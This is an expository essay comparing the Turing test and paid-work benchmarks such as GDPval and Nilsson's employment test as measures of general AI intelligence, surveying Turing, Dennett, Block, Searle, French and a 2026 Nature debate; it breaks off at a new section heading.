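# Passing as human and doing paid work as tests of general AI capability

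## The two kinds of test and what each would have to show

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have never agreed on what a machine would have to do to count as generally intelligent. There are two main proposals. One is that the machine should be able to pass for a person, so that someone questioning it by text cannot tell it from a human. This is the idea behind the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950. The other is that the machine should be able to do paid work to a standard that professionals in the same field would accept.

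Both proposals measure machines against people, as the founders of the field did. Gonçalves (2024) recounts in *Passed the Turing Test* that in 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues defined the AI problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. This definition covers too much. It includes a pocket calculator that multiplies seven-digit numbers, because a child who did the same in her head would be showing intelligence. But the calculator is not showing intelligence, or at least nobody expects it to be good at anything else.

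General intelligence is the ability to do well across many kinds of task, including new ones. A pharmacist who can also learn a card game in an evening and calm down an angry neighbour has it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with general intelligence at about the human level. An example would be a single program that could keep the pharmacy's accounts and then teach fractions to a ten-year-old, without anyone rebuilding it in between. Definitions of AGI differ, and the choice of definition can affect large sums of money. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) cites a dispute over the term's meaning in a 13-billion-dollar contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

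The tasks in these tests fall into three overlapping categories. Testers define human-centred tasks by what people do, such as chatting with a stranger at a bus stop, or borrow them from tests made for people, such as a school history exam. Economically valuable tasks are work that someone pays a person to do, such as filling in a tax return. Open-ended tasks, such as running a café, have no fixed answer and often no fixed end. Some tasks belong to more than one category. Answering a customer's complaint is both conversation and paid work, and running a café is open-ended work that people do to make a living.

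### Turing's game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. The first version of the game has three human players: a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C) of either sex. The interrogator can't see the other two, knows them only as X and Y, and must question them to decide which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, so if asked about the length of his hair, he may describe a woman's haircut. The woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth, though saying that she is the woman doesn't help, because the man can say the same. Ideally, the players type their messages so that the interrogator can't judge by their voices.

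A machine now takes the man's part, and it too may mislead the interrogator. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and about half a minute later receives the answer 105621, which is too low by 100. Both the delay and the error are what one might expect from a person working with pencil and paper. Turing called the hidden players "witnesses", and the word is still used for both humans and machines. The setting is adversarial because the interrogator is trying to expose the machine, which is trying to avoid detection.

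The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his introduction to a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper, understands the game's scoring as a comparison of two error rates, and Temtsin and colleagues follow him. Interrogators play many rounds with the man and the woman, then play with the machine in the man's place. The experimenter counts how often they go wrong in each case. Turing replaced the question about thinking with the question of whether interrogators would go wrong as often with the machine as with the man.

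Many later experimenters have left out the man and the woman and measured the machine against chance. The interrogator talks to one person and one machine and picks the human. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine, and guessing at random would produce a win rate of 50%. This rule and Turing's can give opposite results. Suppose that men fool interrogators in 30 games out of 100 and a machine does so in 35. The machine has done well enough by Turing's rule but fails by the chance rule, since interrogators still spot it about two times in three. Turing's rule shows how hard it is for a person to deceive an interrogator under the same conditions. But pretending to be a woman is different from pretending to be human, and interrogators may simply be better at seeing through one of these pretences. The chance rule, which Turing did not propose,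 avoids that problem.

Turing also changed the players during the paper. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, finds four pairings in the 1950 text: man and woman, machine and woman, machine and machine, and machine and man. Some readers have concluded from the second pairing that the machine has to pass as a woman. Copeland thinks this unlikely, because Turing later gives B's part to a man and, in a 1952 radio discussion, speaks of the machine pretending to be a man. Modern experimenters generally take the goal to be passing as a human of either sex.

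The best-known variant also comes from that radio discussion, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952), held on the BBC's Third Programme in January 1952. Turing replaced the single interrogator with a jury, whose members should not be experts on machines. The jury questions one hidden witness at a time and says whether it is a person or a machine. To pass, the machine must fool a considerable proportion of the jury. Some of the witnesses have to be real people, because otherwise a juror could answer "machine" every time and never be wrong. Turing had already noted a use for questioning a single witness in 1950, when he remarked that examiners play the game without player B whenever they hold an oral examination to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it parrot-fashion.

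The version with two witnesses is now called the three-party test, and the version with one witness the two-party test. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, give two reasons to think the three-party test is harder for the machine. The interrogator can compare the machine's answers with a real person's, rather than with a general idea of how people talk. The interrogator also knows that exactly one witness is a machine, while in a two-party test a trusting or suspicious interrogator can end up giving every witness the same verdict. Copeland argues that the three-party format also helps the machine in one way, because it prevents jurors who are determined not to be fooled from calling too many witnesses machines. A result from one version therefore does not automatically apply to the other.

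Turing also did not say how many interrogators to use or how much the machine's makers may coach it. Coaching matters today because experimenters often give a model a persona prompt, an instruction to play a particular kind of person with a given manner of writing. Gonçalves argues that such preparation disqualifies the player. He cites a lecture from about 1951 in which Turing said that arranging a machine's experiences to build it into an intended form would be "a gross form of cheating", and he concludes that nobody has ever seen a practical Turing test. Yet in the 1952 broadcast, as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot reports in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, Turing allowed the machine all sorts of tricks to make it seem more human. A persona prompt seems closer to one of those tricks than to arranging a machine's experiences, but we can't be sure from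 what Turing said.

### Seventy per cent after five minutes

Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Interrogators would therefore be wrong at least 30 per cent of the time. This is the most quoted number in his paper, and people have often taken it as the pass mark, although it was a prediction and not one of the rules. Temtsin and colleagues give the example of an event held for the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death, whose organisers relied on the figure when they announced that a chatbot had passed.

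The paper gives little support to that reading. Turing introduces the sentence as a statement of his own beliefs, several pages after explaining how to compare the error rates, and that comparison involves no percentage or time limit. His remarks on the radio fit a 70 per cent pass mark even less well. The mathematician Max Newman supposed that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, and Turing agreed, saying it would take at least a hundred years. If fooling three interrogators in ten for five minutes counted as passing, he would have predicted the same event for about 2000 in the paper and for after 2050 on the radio. It is simpler to suppose that he expected machines to do fairly well by 2000 and to need much longer for the full game.

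Gonçalves goes further and doubts that Turing meant anyone to recruit players. Two sentences after the prediction, Turing also predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, and Gonçalves takes the 30 per cent as a round-number illustration of that change in attitude. On his account, the game's conditions keep shifting because it is a thought experiment. But Turing also wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his beliefs would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment, a remark Gonçalves treats as rhetoric in favour of research on learning machines. Temtsin and colleagues read Turing's paper as instructions that experimenters can and should follow, but their reading doesn't make the prediction a pass mark either.

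### How a work benchmark works

A benchmark is a set of tasks and a scoring method for comparing AI systems. In a basic work benchmark, a professional supplies a piece of work from their job and the request that led to it. A model receives the same request and produces its own version. A grader, either a person or another model, then compares the two.

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, shows what this involves in practice. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine largest sectors of the American economy, all of them done mostly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, which is the finished work the professional would hand over, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan (OpenAI, *Measuring the performance of our models on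 real-world tasks*, 2025). Other professionals review each task for realism, and a typical task takes an expert about seven hours. Graders from the same occupation see the request and rank the unlabelled deliverables from the model and the professional. The win-or-tie rate is the share of tasks on which they judge the model's work to be as good as or better than the professional's.

This partly resembles Turing's game, since in both a person judges the output of hidden authors, at least one of them human. But the grader has to say which piece of work is better, regardless of who made it. Patwardhan and colleagues admit that who made it could still affect the grading, because the models had recognisable habits. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, occasionally called itself Grok. Such clues may bias the grading in a work benchmark, whereas the interrogator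 in Turing's game is supposed to look for them.

The design only suits work with a request that someone can write down in full and a product that someone can hand over. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore leave out manual labour, tasks that depend on talking to other people, and tasks that require a lot of unwritten know-how. The model also gets only one attempt and can't ask a client questions or revise its work. Open-ended tasks, such as running a café, are even harder to test this way because they produce no final document to compare with a professional's. A tester would have to measure something else, perhaps how much money the café has after a year.

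### What a good score would mean

Doing well on one of these tests shows that a machine has general intelligence only if the test has what psychologists call construct validity, meaning that it measures the quality it is said to measure.

A driving test lasts less than an hour, and usually no child runs into the road, no fog comes down and no police officer directs traffic onto the wrong side. Examiners pass candidates without seeing them handle these situations, and this mostly works because people who can manage the test route share many other abilities. They know how children behave, they can read unfamiliar gestures, and they want to stay alive. The examiner observes a small part of driving and infers the rest from facts about people that the test doesn't check. A machine that drove the same route perfectly might or might not have those abilities, and the examiner couldn't tell from the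 route alone. The long record of human drivers who passed and went on to drive safely doesn't show whether the same inference holds for a machine.

The same doubt applies to both tests. A person who can chat sensibly about a sonnet can usually also follow a recipe, and a lawyer who writes a good brief can usually explain it to the client, but whether such abilities occur together in machines needs to be tested. Either test needs less evidence if it is used to support a narrower claim. Jones and Bergen leave aside whether the Turing test measures general intelligence and call it a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a system can stand in for a real person without the other party noticing. That claim requires no inference from conversation to other abilities. Results on a work benchmark can likewise support the narrow claim that a model drafts good care plans, which is worth knowing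 whatever else the model can or cannot do.

It also matters whether a test offers a sufficient sign of intelligence or a necessary one. A sufficient sign appears only in intelligent things, and a necessary sign appears in all of them. Copeland illustrates the difference with breathing. Unaided breathing is a sufficient sign of life but not a necessary one, because a patient on a ventilator is also alive. Turing offered success in his game as a sufficient sign at most. A machine that fails may still be intelligent, since he granted that it might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is too unlike what a person does for the machine to win. A man pretending to be a computer would likewise lose as soon as he had to do arithmetic.

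Paid work is not a necessary sign of general intelligence either. A six-year-old has general intelligence but could not do any of the 44 occupations in GDPval. Doing one paid task is not a sufficient sign, because calculators replaced clerks who did sums for a living, and calculators do not have general intelligence. Anyone who treats paid work as sufficient has to mean a wide range of it and say how wide.

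There are three views of these tests. The first is that a machine that can pass as human under free questioning has shown general intelligence, because a conversation can turn to almost anything people know about. The second is that paid work is the better measure, because it is so varied and someone has to be satisfied with the result. The third is that a machine can do well on either test without the wider abilities that a person with the same score would have. Some of the disagreement is about what to call intelligence, which experiments will not settle, but much of it is about questions of fact: whether interrogators can pick out the machine, and how far that depends on their time and knowledge; how AI's work compares with a professional's; whether a system that can do each of an accountant's tasks can do the accountant's job; and whether the systems that do best on one kind of test also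 do best on the other.

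## The case that passing as human in conversation shows general intelligence

The argument for the Turing test starts from the range of questions it allows. Turing thought that questions and answers could cover almost any field of human endeavour a tester wished to include. His examples include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, an addition problem and a chess endgame. A chess program could handle only the endgame. Because the interrogator doesn't announce the questions beforehand, the machine's makers can't prepare an answer to each one. A machine that passes must therefore have either a huge number of separate skills or some general way of handling unfamiliar questions. Conducting the test in typed text also excludes abilities that have little to do with thought. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against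 an aeroplane.

Turing's other reason concerns how we know that anyone else has a mind. In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said he would not accept a machine as the equal of a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that, taken strictly, this standard rules out other people too, since the only way to be certain that a man thinks is to be that man. People avoid this problem by adopting the polite convention that everyone thinks.

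Turing then imagined an examiner questioning a witness about a sonnet the witness had written. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and the witness says that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison, the witness answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one. These four exchanges require the witness to know about metre, flattery, Dickens and how people use general terms, and most of the questions build on the previous answer. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that could sustain such a conversation "an easy contrivance". Turing took that phrase to cover devices such as a recording of someone reading a sonnet,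 with a switch to turn it on.

Passing as human does not show that a machine feels anything. Turing accepted that consciousness is mysterious, but he did not think the mystery had to be solved before we could answer whether machines can think. That position is reasonable if general intelligence depends on what a machine can do.

The comparison with other people is weaker than it looks, though. The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* objects that we accept any human being as a thinker on sight, and use conversation only to judge how well they think. As a description this is right. Nobody doubts that a man asleep on a train can think, because we know he is human. We have no such knowledge about a machine, so we have to rely much more on the conversation. That seems to me a reason to ask a machine harder questions than we would ask a stranger, but not to ignore its answers.

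### Dennett's quick probe

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2004), in *Can Machines Think?*, an essay first published in 1985, used a test for great cities to explain why a short conversation could support a conclusion as large as general intelligence. By this test, a city is great if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional athletic contest, and eat a particular French dish of pike dumplings for lunch. The test works because a city that can offer all this on any day of the year will almost certainly have thousands of other things too, even though the dumplings themselves don't make it great. The visitor can therefore judge the city without a survey. Dennett called this sort of test a quick probe.

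Conversation is a good quick probe because ordinary sentences take a surprising amount of knowledge to follow. Dennett borrowed an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd. If a committee denied a group a parade permit because "they advocated violence", "they" refers to the group. If the verb is "feared" instead, "they" refers to the committee. The grammar is the same in both cases, so the reader has to know something about committees, parades and why officials refuse permits. An interrogator can make up any number of such sentences, on any subject.

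Dennett also described how to cheat on the city test. Great Falls, Montana, could get onto his list by hiring some basketball players, forty musicians and a quick-order dumpling chef, and renting a cheap Rembrandt. A quick probe works only if nobody has designed the thing being tested to pass it. Dennett thought the unrestricted Turing test was safe from this because a program's makers can't know what the interrogator will ask. For a long time, the evidence supported him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, questioning that was not very subtle exposed all the programs entered in the 1990s for the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing-test contest.

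Today's systems come closer to the Great Falls case. Their developers train them on much of what people have written, including Winograd's sentences and many discussions of the answers. A system that gets the parade permit right may be repeating an answer from its training data. The interrogator therefore has to write new sentences, and Dennett's argument applies only to interrogators who do.

William Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, takes up Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing and describes a kind of judge for each. A credulous judge is an ordinary person who chats for a while and notices nothing odd, or doesn't care. An incredulous judge is an expert who looks for what is missing. Rapaport thinks that current systems pass with credulous judges and fail with incredulous ones. One of his examples is a conversation with Eliza, a 1960s program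 that matched patterns in what the user typed and replied with canned responses. The user was pretending to be Hamlet. Late in the conversation Eliza repeated an earlier remark, and by chance the two lines side by side prompted a new idea about the play that was entirely the user's own.

Rapaport lists eighteen things for an incredulous judge to check, including whether the system asks questions out of real curiosity, makes plans and carries them out, remembers what people have said, and cares whether a statement is true. He admits that AI systems improve almost daily and may already do some of what he says they can't. One contributor to *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, points out that newer models write out their reasoning, set subgoals and return to them after a dead end, which meets at least part of the item about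 plans.

A deeper problem with the essay is that Rapaport also holds that intelligence is in the eye of the judge, much as the best dish in a televised cooking contest is whichever one the judges prefer. If that were all there was to intelligence, a credulous judge could never be mistaken, but Rapaport clearly thinks credulous judges are often mistaken. His list makes better sense if judges can be wrong about intelligence. It can then serve as a useful guide for applying Dennett's probe.

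### The 2026 argument

In February 2026, *Nature* published the fullest recent version of the case, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues. The four authors, who work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science, argue that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, already have human-level intelligence. Their argument has four premises.

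1. General intelligence is sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive ability. Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance within them. Clear cases fix what "sufficient" means. People have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't, and no exact line runs between them.
2. The fair comparison is with one person. No individual has mastered both number theory and physics, and nobody is free of error, so we can't demand these things of a machine.
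3. We work out that other people are intelligent from what they do and say, without looking inside their heads. No single test settles the matter, but evidence accumulates, and we should treat machines in the same way.
4. The evidence for LLMs has now accumulated.

Chen and colleagues sort this evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The Turing-test tier consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. For this tier, Johnson cites a 2025 experiment in which interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. The expert tier consists of gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues hold that LLMs have reached the first two tiers. They don't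 require the third for general intelligence, and hardly any human reaches it.

The argument from these premises is an inference to the best explanation. A doctor makes one when a patient has a fever, a rash and a recent trip abroad, and a single disease fits all three better than coincidence does. General ability would explain the conversation, the olympiad medals and the PhD-level problems together, whereas a sceptic needs a separate explanation for each. This argument is stronger than one based on the Turing test alone, because a chatbot that had only learnt to sound human would fail the olympiad.

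The word "tier" can mislead, however, because it suggests that anything that reaches a higher tier also has all the easier abilities. As with the driving test, that is a fair assumption about people, but we don't know whether it holds for machines. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses what the philosopher Susan Schneider calls savant AI, a system that is superhuman in some restricted uses and far below human ability elsewhere. If LLMs are like this, an olympiad medal is evidence of their ability in mathematics but of little else.

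*Turing cycles*, a short reply to the *Nature* article, goes further and calls human-level intelligence a complicated grab bag of abilities, so the answer to the question in the article's title is yes in one sense and no in another. Chen and colleagues could accept much of this, since they require only enough of these abilities, not all of them. They would still need to explain which abilities a machine may lack.

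### Bodies, goals and mistakes

Much of the *Nature* article argues against supposed requirements for general intelligence. A machine does not need a human-like design or a body. The physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and people would readily credit an alien who spoke to us only by radio with general intelligence. A machine does not need to learn quickly either. A chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year, although researchers who regard acquiring new skills as the mark of intelligence would dispute the comparison.

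In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story objects that the authors define general intelligence by the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, then dismiss tasks involving movement as an anthropocentric bias, even though their definition was already anthropocentric. The objection is fair, though "almost all" leaves room to exclude some tasks. Will Conner adds that Hawking was an embodied human being who acted for himself with the help of machines. Hawking's case shows that intelligence can survive the loss of movement, but not that it can develop in something that never moved.

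Chen and colleagues accept that LLMs don't form independent goals or act unprompted, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone consulted it. Conner finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations, and he objects that the oracle comparison assumes the opposite. A contributor at Leiter Reports argues that in an open-ended situation, where nobody has set the task, someone has to decide what is worth doing, and if the user always decides, then the generality belongs to the user. Most of a new café manager's job, for example, is noticing things like the milk running low or two of the staff no longer speaking to each other. Another contributor replies that companies keep their models from developing their own goals because such goals would be dangerous, and that researchers have built experimental agents that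 do generate them.

He may well be right that the limitation is a design choice. But a conversation can't settle the question, because each message from the interrogator gives the machine something to do next. Of the abilities that might belong to general intelligence, a Turing test is probably worst at detecting the ability to decide what to do without being asked.

The authors defend LLMs' mistakes by pointing out, correctly, that people also have false memories and biases and assert them with confidence. A better objection in the *Daily Nous* discussion concerns the kind of mistake LLMs make. A philosophy professor can tell you roughly where her knowledge runs out, and most of her errors will lie beyond that point, but a commenter thinks that an LLM's errors are completely unpredictable. This objection would weaken if models became good at marking their own doubtful answers, which testers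 can measure.

### A machine that looks up its answers

All the arguments so far treat sensible conversation as evidence of intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could converse sensibly with, in his comparison, the intelligence of a toaster. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation of a certain length, say an hour. When the judge types a first line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that line and prints the next one. When the judge types again, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on for the hour. The machine would do as well as the programmers who wrote its lines. "Sensible" has to be a loose term here. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber recalls Block's example of a judge who asks to hear some nonsense, in which case nonsense is the right reply.

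The table would be very large. Suppose that the interrogator types 160 words in all, which takes a few minutes, and that there are 10 plausible choices for each word. There are then 100 possibilities after two words and 10¹⁶⁰ after 160, and the machine would need an entry for each. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so the table would have about 10⁸⁰ entries for every atom.

Even with only 4 plausible continuations per word, the table would still have about 2 × 10⁹⁶ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A shorter conversation reduces the size much further. If the interrogator types only 20 words, with 10 continuations for each, the table needs 10²⁰ entries, which is wildly impractical but physically possible. The argument from size therefore grows stronger with every word the interrogator types, and it has little force when the machine has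 only answered a greeting and a question about the weather.

For a conversation of reasonable length, the table Block describes would be too large to exist, so a real machine that passes must be working out its replies from something vastly smaller. But Block's point was about what intelligence is, and the size of the table doesn't answer it. If a machine could in principle hold the conversation without intelligence, then holding the conversation is different from being intelligent, however big the machine would have to be. The philosopher Tim Maudlin raises this objection against Chen and colleagues on both blogs, and it is a good one against a definition of general intelligence purely in terms of the tasks a system can do.

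The objection that passing doesn't logically prove intelligence is much weaker against the argument that passing is evidence of it. Shieber defends the Turing test as evidence. He argues that any physical machine can store only a limited amount of information, so a long enough conversation can make it extremely improbable that an unintelligent machine would pass.

Maudlin replies to the point about size that once we admit an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, it is an open question how large that system must be. He says LLMs prove that it can easily fit inside the universe. The proof fails because it assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the matter in dispute. But he is right that many kinds of system are possible between Block's table and a thinking person. A fairly compact one might get through most conversations using shallow regularities in how people talk,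 and the 10¹⁶⁰ figure has no bearing on whether it could.

### The Chinese Room

John Searle's objection in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) applies to programs of any size. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside push slips of paper with Chinese characters through a slot. He looks up the shapes, copies out other shapes as the rules direct, and pushes the results back. The rules are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, though he has no idea what any of it means. Searle argues that a computer likewise handles symbols by their form (syntax) without grasping their meaning (semantics), so running the right program can't be enough for understanding.

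The most popular reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the man, the rulebook and the slips of paper together understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, which would make him the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that we should question the system rather than the man, and that if we asked in Chinese, the answer would be "yes, of course I understand". People tend to keep the intuitions they had before hearing this exchange.

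Whether Searle is right may not matter here. He stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so the room can answer questions about recipes, leases and proofs from anyone who writes to it in Chinese. If general intelligence means what a system can do, the room has a great deal of it, and Searle's argument, if correct, shows that a system can have that ability without understanding.

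The Catholic philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, would call this cheating. He thinks Chen and colleagues' definition of intelligence is circular, since a "cognitive" task is presumably one that takes intelligence. He also thinks it is too broad, as defining gold as a yellow metal would be, because that would include pyrite. On his view, real intelligence consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. He argues that computers respond only to the physical properties of symbols, so they only simulate intelligence. He thinks we know this from the kind of methods they use, rather than by inference to the best explanation, just as we know that the stage magicians Penn and Teller aren't doing real magic.

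The charge of circularity is fair, but it is easy to fix by dropping the word "cognitive" and listing the tasks. I find the comparison with magicians less convincing. A magician only appears to saw a woman in half, whereas a program that proves a theorem produces a real proof that mathematicians can use. Simulating grief or delight may well differ from having it, but it is hard to say what a simulated proof, or a workable plan for moving house, lacks except the inner grasp that Feser has made part of his definition. He is entitled to define the word that way, but his definition doesn't help us determine what the machine can do.

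### Seagulls and breakfast cereal

Block and Searle thought the Turing test too easy. The cognitive scientist Robert French argued in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) that it is too hard, because it tests for human intelligence rather than intelligence in general. He imagined an island whose inhabitants have only ever seen one kind of flying animal, the seagull. They agree that a thing can fly if nobody can tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters and bats can fly but fail this test, which identifies only things that fly like seagulls.

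French argued that something similar happens when an interrogator asks about associations that people have without being aware of them. If asked to rate "Flugblogs" from 0 to 10 as a name for a new breakfast cereal, most English speakers will give it a low score, although nobody taught them to. The interrogator can put the question to a hundred people in the street beforehand and then see which witness gives the usual sort of answer. French thought that only something that had lived a human life could reliably give such answers. In *Science* in 2012 he offered another example. If you put your palms together, fold the two middle fingers down until their knuckles touch, and try to part each of the other pairs of fingers in turn, you will find that the ring fingers barely separate.

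The seagull argument shows that something can be intelligent without passing as human, which Turing had already conceded in 1950. But it doesn't weaken the claim that anything that passes is intelligent, because in the analogy only something that flies could be mistaken for a seagull on radar for long.

French's prediction about machines has held up less well than his logic. People reveal their associations in what they write, for instance in jokes about brand names, and a system trained on enough writing can learn many of them without having had the experiences behind them. The finger puzzle is now in a published article, so a machine could have read the answer there.

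Turing expected a machine in his game to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes, since accuracy would give it away. A win therefore reflects both general ability and skill at imitating a human, and a very able machine that did not imitate one would lose quickly.

### Two replies in *Nature*

*Nature* printed two letters that raise newer objections to Chen and colleagues' article. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of their letter, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus say that Chen and colleagues confuse success on benchmarks with robust generality. They recall that the term AGI stood for flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. High marks on known tests don't establish that ability,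 and developers can train for the tests. They say the Turing test has the same problem, since the chatbot Eugene Goostman got its reported pass by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges.

They support this with two kinds of evidence. Studies of medical AI found models that stayed accurate when key inputs were missing but became unstable after small changes to the questions. If a model still gives the right diagnosis without the information it needs, it must be getting the answer from somewhere else, perhaps the wording. In another experiment, people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their ratings often agreed, but they used different criteria, and when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people withheld judgement while the models gave confident verdicts. Marcus and his co-authors conclude that similar behaviour can come from different processes.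 They compare this to a classic experiment in which pigeons learnt to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen, though nobody supposed that the pigeons could reason about people.

The letter succeeds against anyone who infers general intelligence from a list of test scores. It is a weaker objection to inferring general intelligence from behaviour than it was meant to be, because all of its evidence is behavioural too. Researchers found the weakness of the medical models by changing the questions, and they found the difference in judgement by looking at how confident the models were and what reasons they gave. An interrogator could do the same. The experiments therefore show that the usual tests are too easy, a conclusion Dennett would have welcomed, and suggest how to make them harder.

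Marcus and his co-authors also play down LLMs' solutions to some of the Erdős problems, a set of open questions in mathematics. They argue that the solutions mostly recombined known techniques and that some of the problems were more obscure than deep. Their argument was about what AI had solved by early 2026, and it doesn't apply to the harder problems AI has solved since.

The other letter, Alfredo Vannacci's *AI and the human mind* (2026), disputes the premise that we should treat people and machines alike. Vannacci argues that we don't yet know how the human mind produces behaviour, and that we have no explanation of that behaviour that leaves out intelligence. But people designed LLMs and know their operating principle, which is the statistical prediction of tokens (words or pieces of words). In Vannacci's view, that mechanism already explains what LLMs do, so we don't need intelligence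 to explain it. To establish AGI, someone would have to show that a system does something its known mechanism can't account for.

No machine could meet this condition, since everything a machine does comes from its mechanism. People might eventually fail it too. If neuroscientists could explain every remark you make by the firing of your neurons, nobody would conclude that you had never been intelligent, because a remark can be explained by both neurons and intelligence. Rapaport points out that if someone asked what he was doing, "firing neurons" would be a true answer, but he would also be writing an essay. Vannacci might reply that people would still count as intelligent because we took the concept of intelligence from them. That may be right, but then they would count because they are human, and it would no longer matter whether their behaviour could be explained.

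We probably also don't know the mechanism in the sense he needs. "Token prediction" describes what the first stage of training rewards, but tells us very little about what goes on inside the trained network. Contributors at Leiter Reports mention researchers who have traced circuits inside LLMs that pick up a new pattern from the input text and continue it. They add that developers now also train models by rewarding correct answers to problems. Turing foresaw this situation and wanted his game to admit machines whose makers could not satisfactorily describe how they worked, because they had built them by largely experimental methods.

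Still, Vannacci's letter makes a point worth keeping, and Maudlin states it better. In a grocer's shop, you can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If you learnt that many people had spent years making things that look like apples, a glance would no longer be enough, and it wouldn't be prejudiced to look more closely. Developers have trained LLMs on an enormous amount of human writing, so we should expect them to sound like people whether or not they have the abilities that usually go with sounding that way.

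When someone talks sensibly about sailing, we conclude that they know how to sail, or have at least thought about it, because they can't have read everything written about it. An LLM may have read most of it, so the same conversation is weaker evidence in its case. How much weaker depends on the questions. Asking what it thinks of catamarans will tell you almost nothing. You will learn more by inventing a harbour, giving the boat a jammed rudder and a crew of two who can't swim, and asking how to get in before dark.

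## The case for paid work as the measure of general capability

An interrogator looking for questions that a machine's makers didn't prepare could draw them from paid work. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with what he called the employment test. The Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reports that to pass it, AI programs would have to do the jobs people ordinarily do. Nilsson wanted to measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably, so a machine could score 5 per cent one year and 12 per cent a few years later.

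Nilsson meant his test to cover the whole labour market. The sample of jobs on one of his lecture slides includes meeting planner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer, but also housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper. The Foresight Institute treats another well-known challenge, making coffee in a randomly chosen home, as a special case of Nilsson's test.

Nilsson also wanted researchers to build "educable" systems rather than a special program for each job. These systems would start with modest abilities and learn any of thousands of jobs, as a school leaver does. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) adopted this as their practical goal in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, because they thought human intelligence too varied to measure in fine detail. They contrasted such systems with IBM's Watson, which had beaten two champions at the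 quiz show *Jeopardy*. Engineers would have had to reprogram much of Watson to move it into insurance, and Adams and colleagues compared this to performing brain surgery on a person whenever she met a new sort of task.

The best-known version of the idea is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than Nilsson's test in one respect, since he asked only for acceptable work. A machine that kept accounts as well as a competent bookkeeper would count toward passing his test but not toward meeting the Charter's definition. "Highly autonomous" also rules out a system that needs someone to check all its work. But the Charter's definition leaves out Nilsson's condition about learning, and because it says "most", a system could meet it while being useless at nearly half of economically valuable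 work.

### A million dollars

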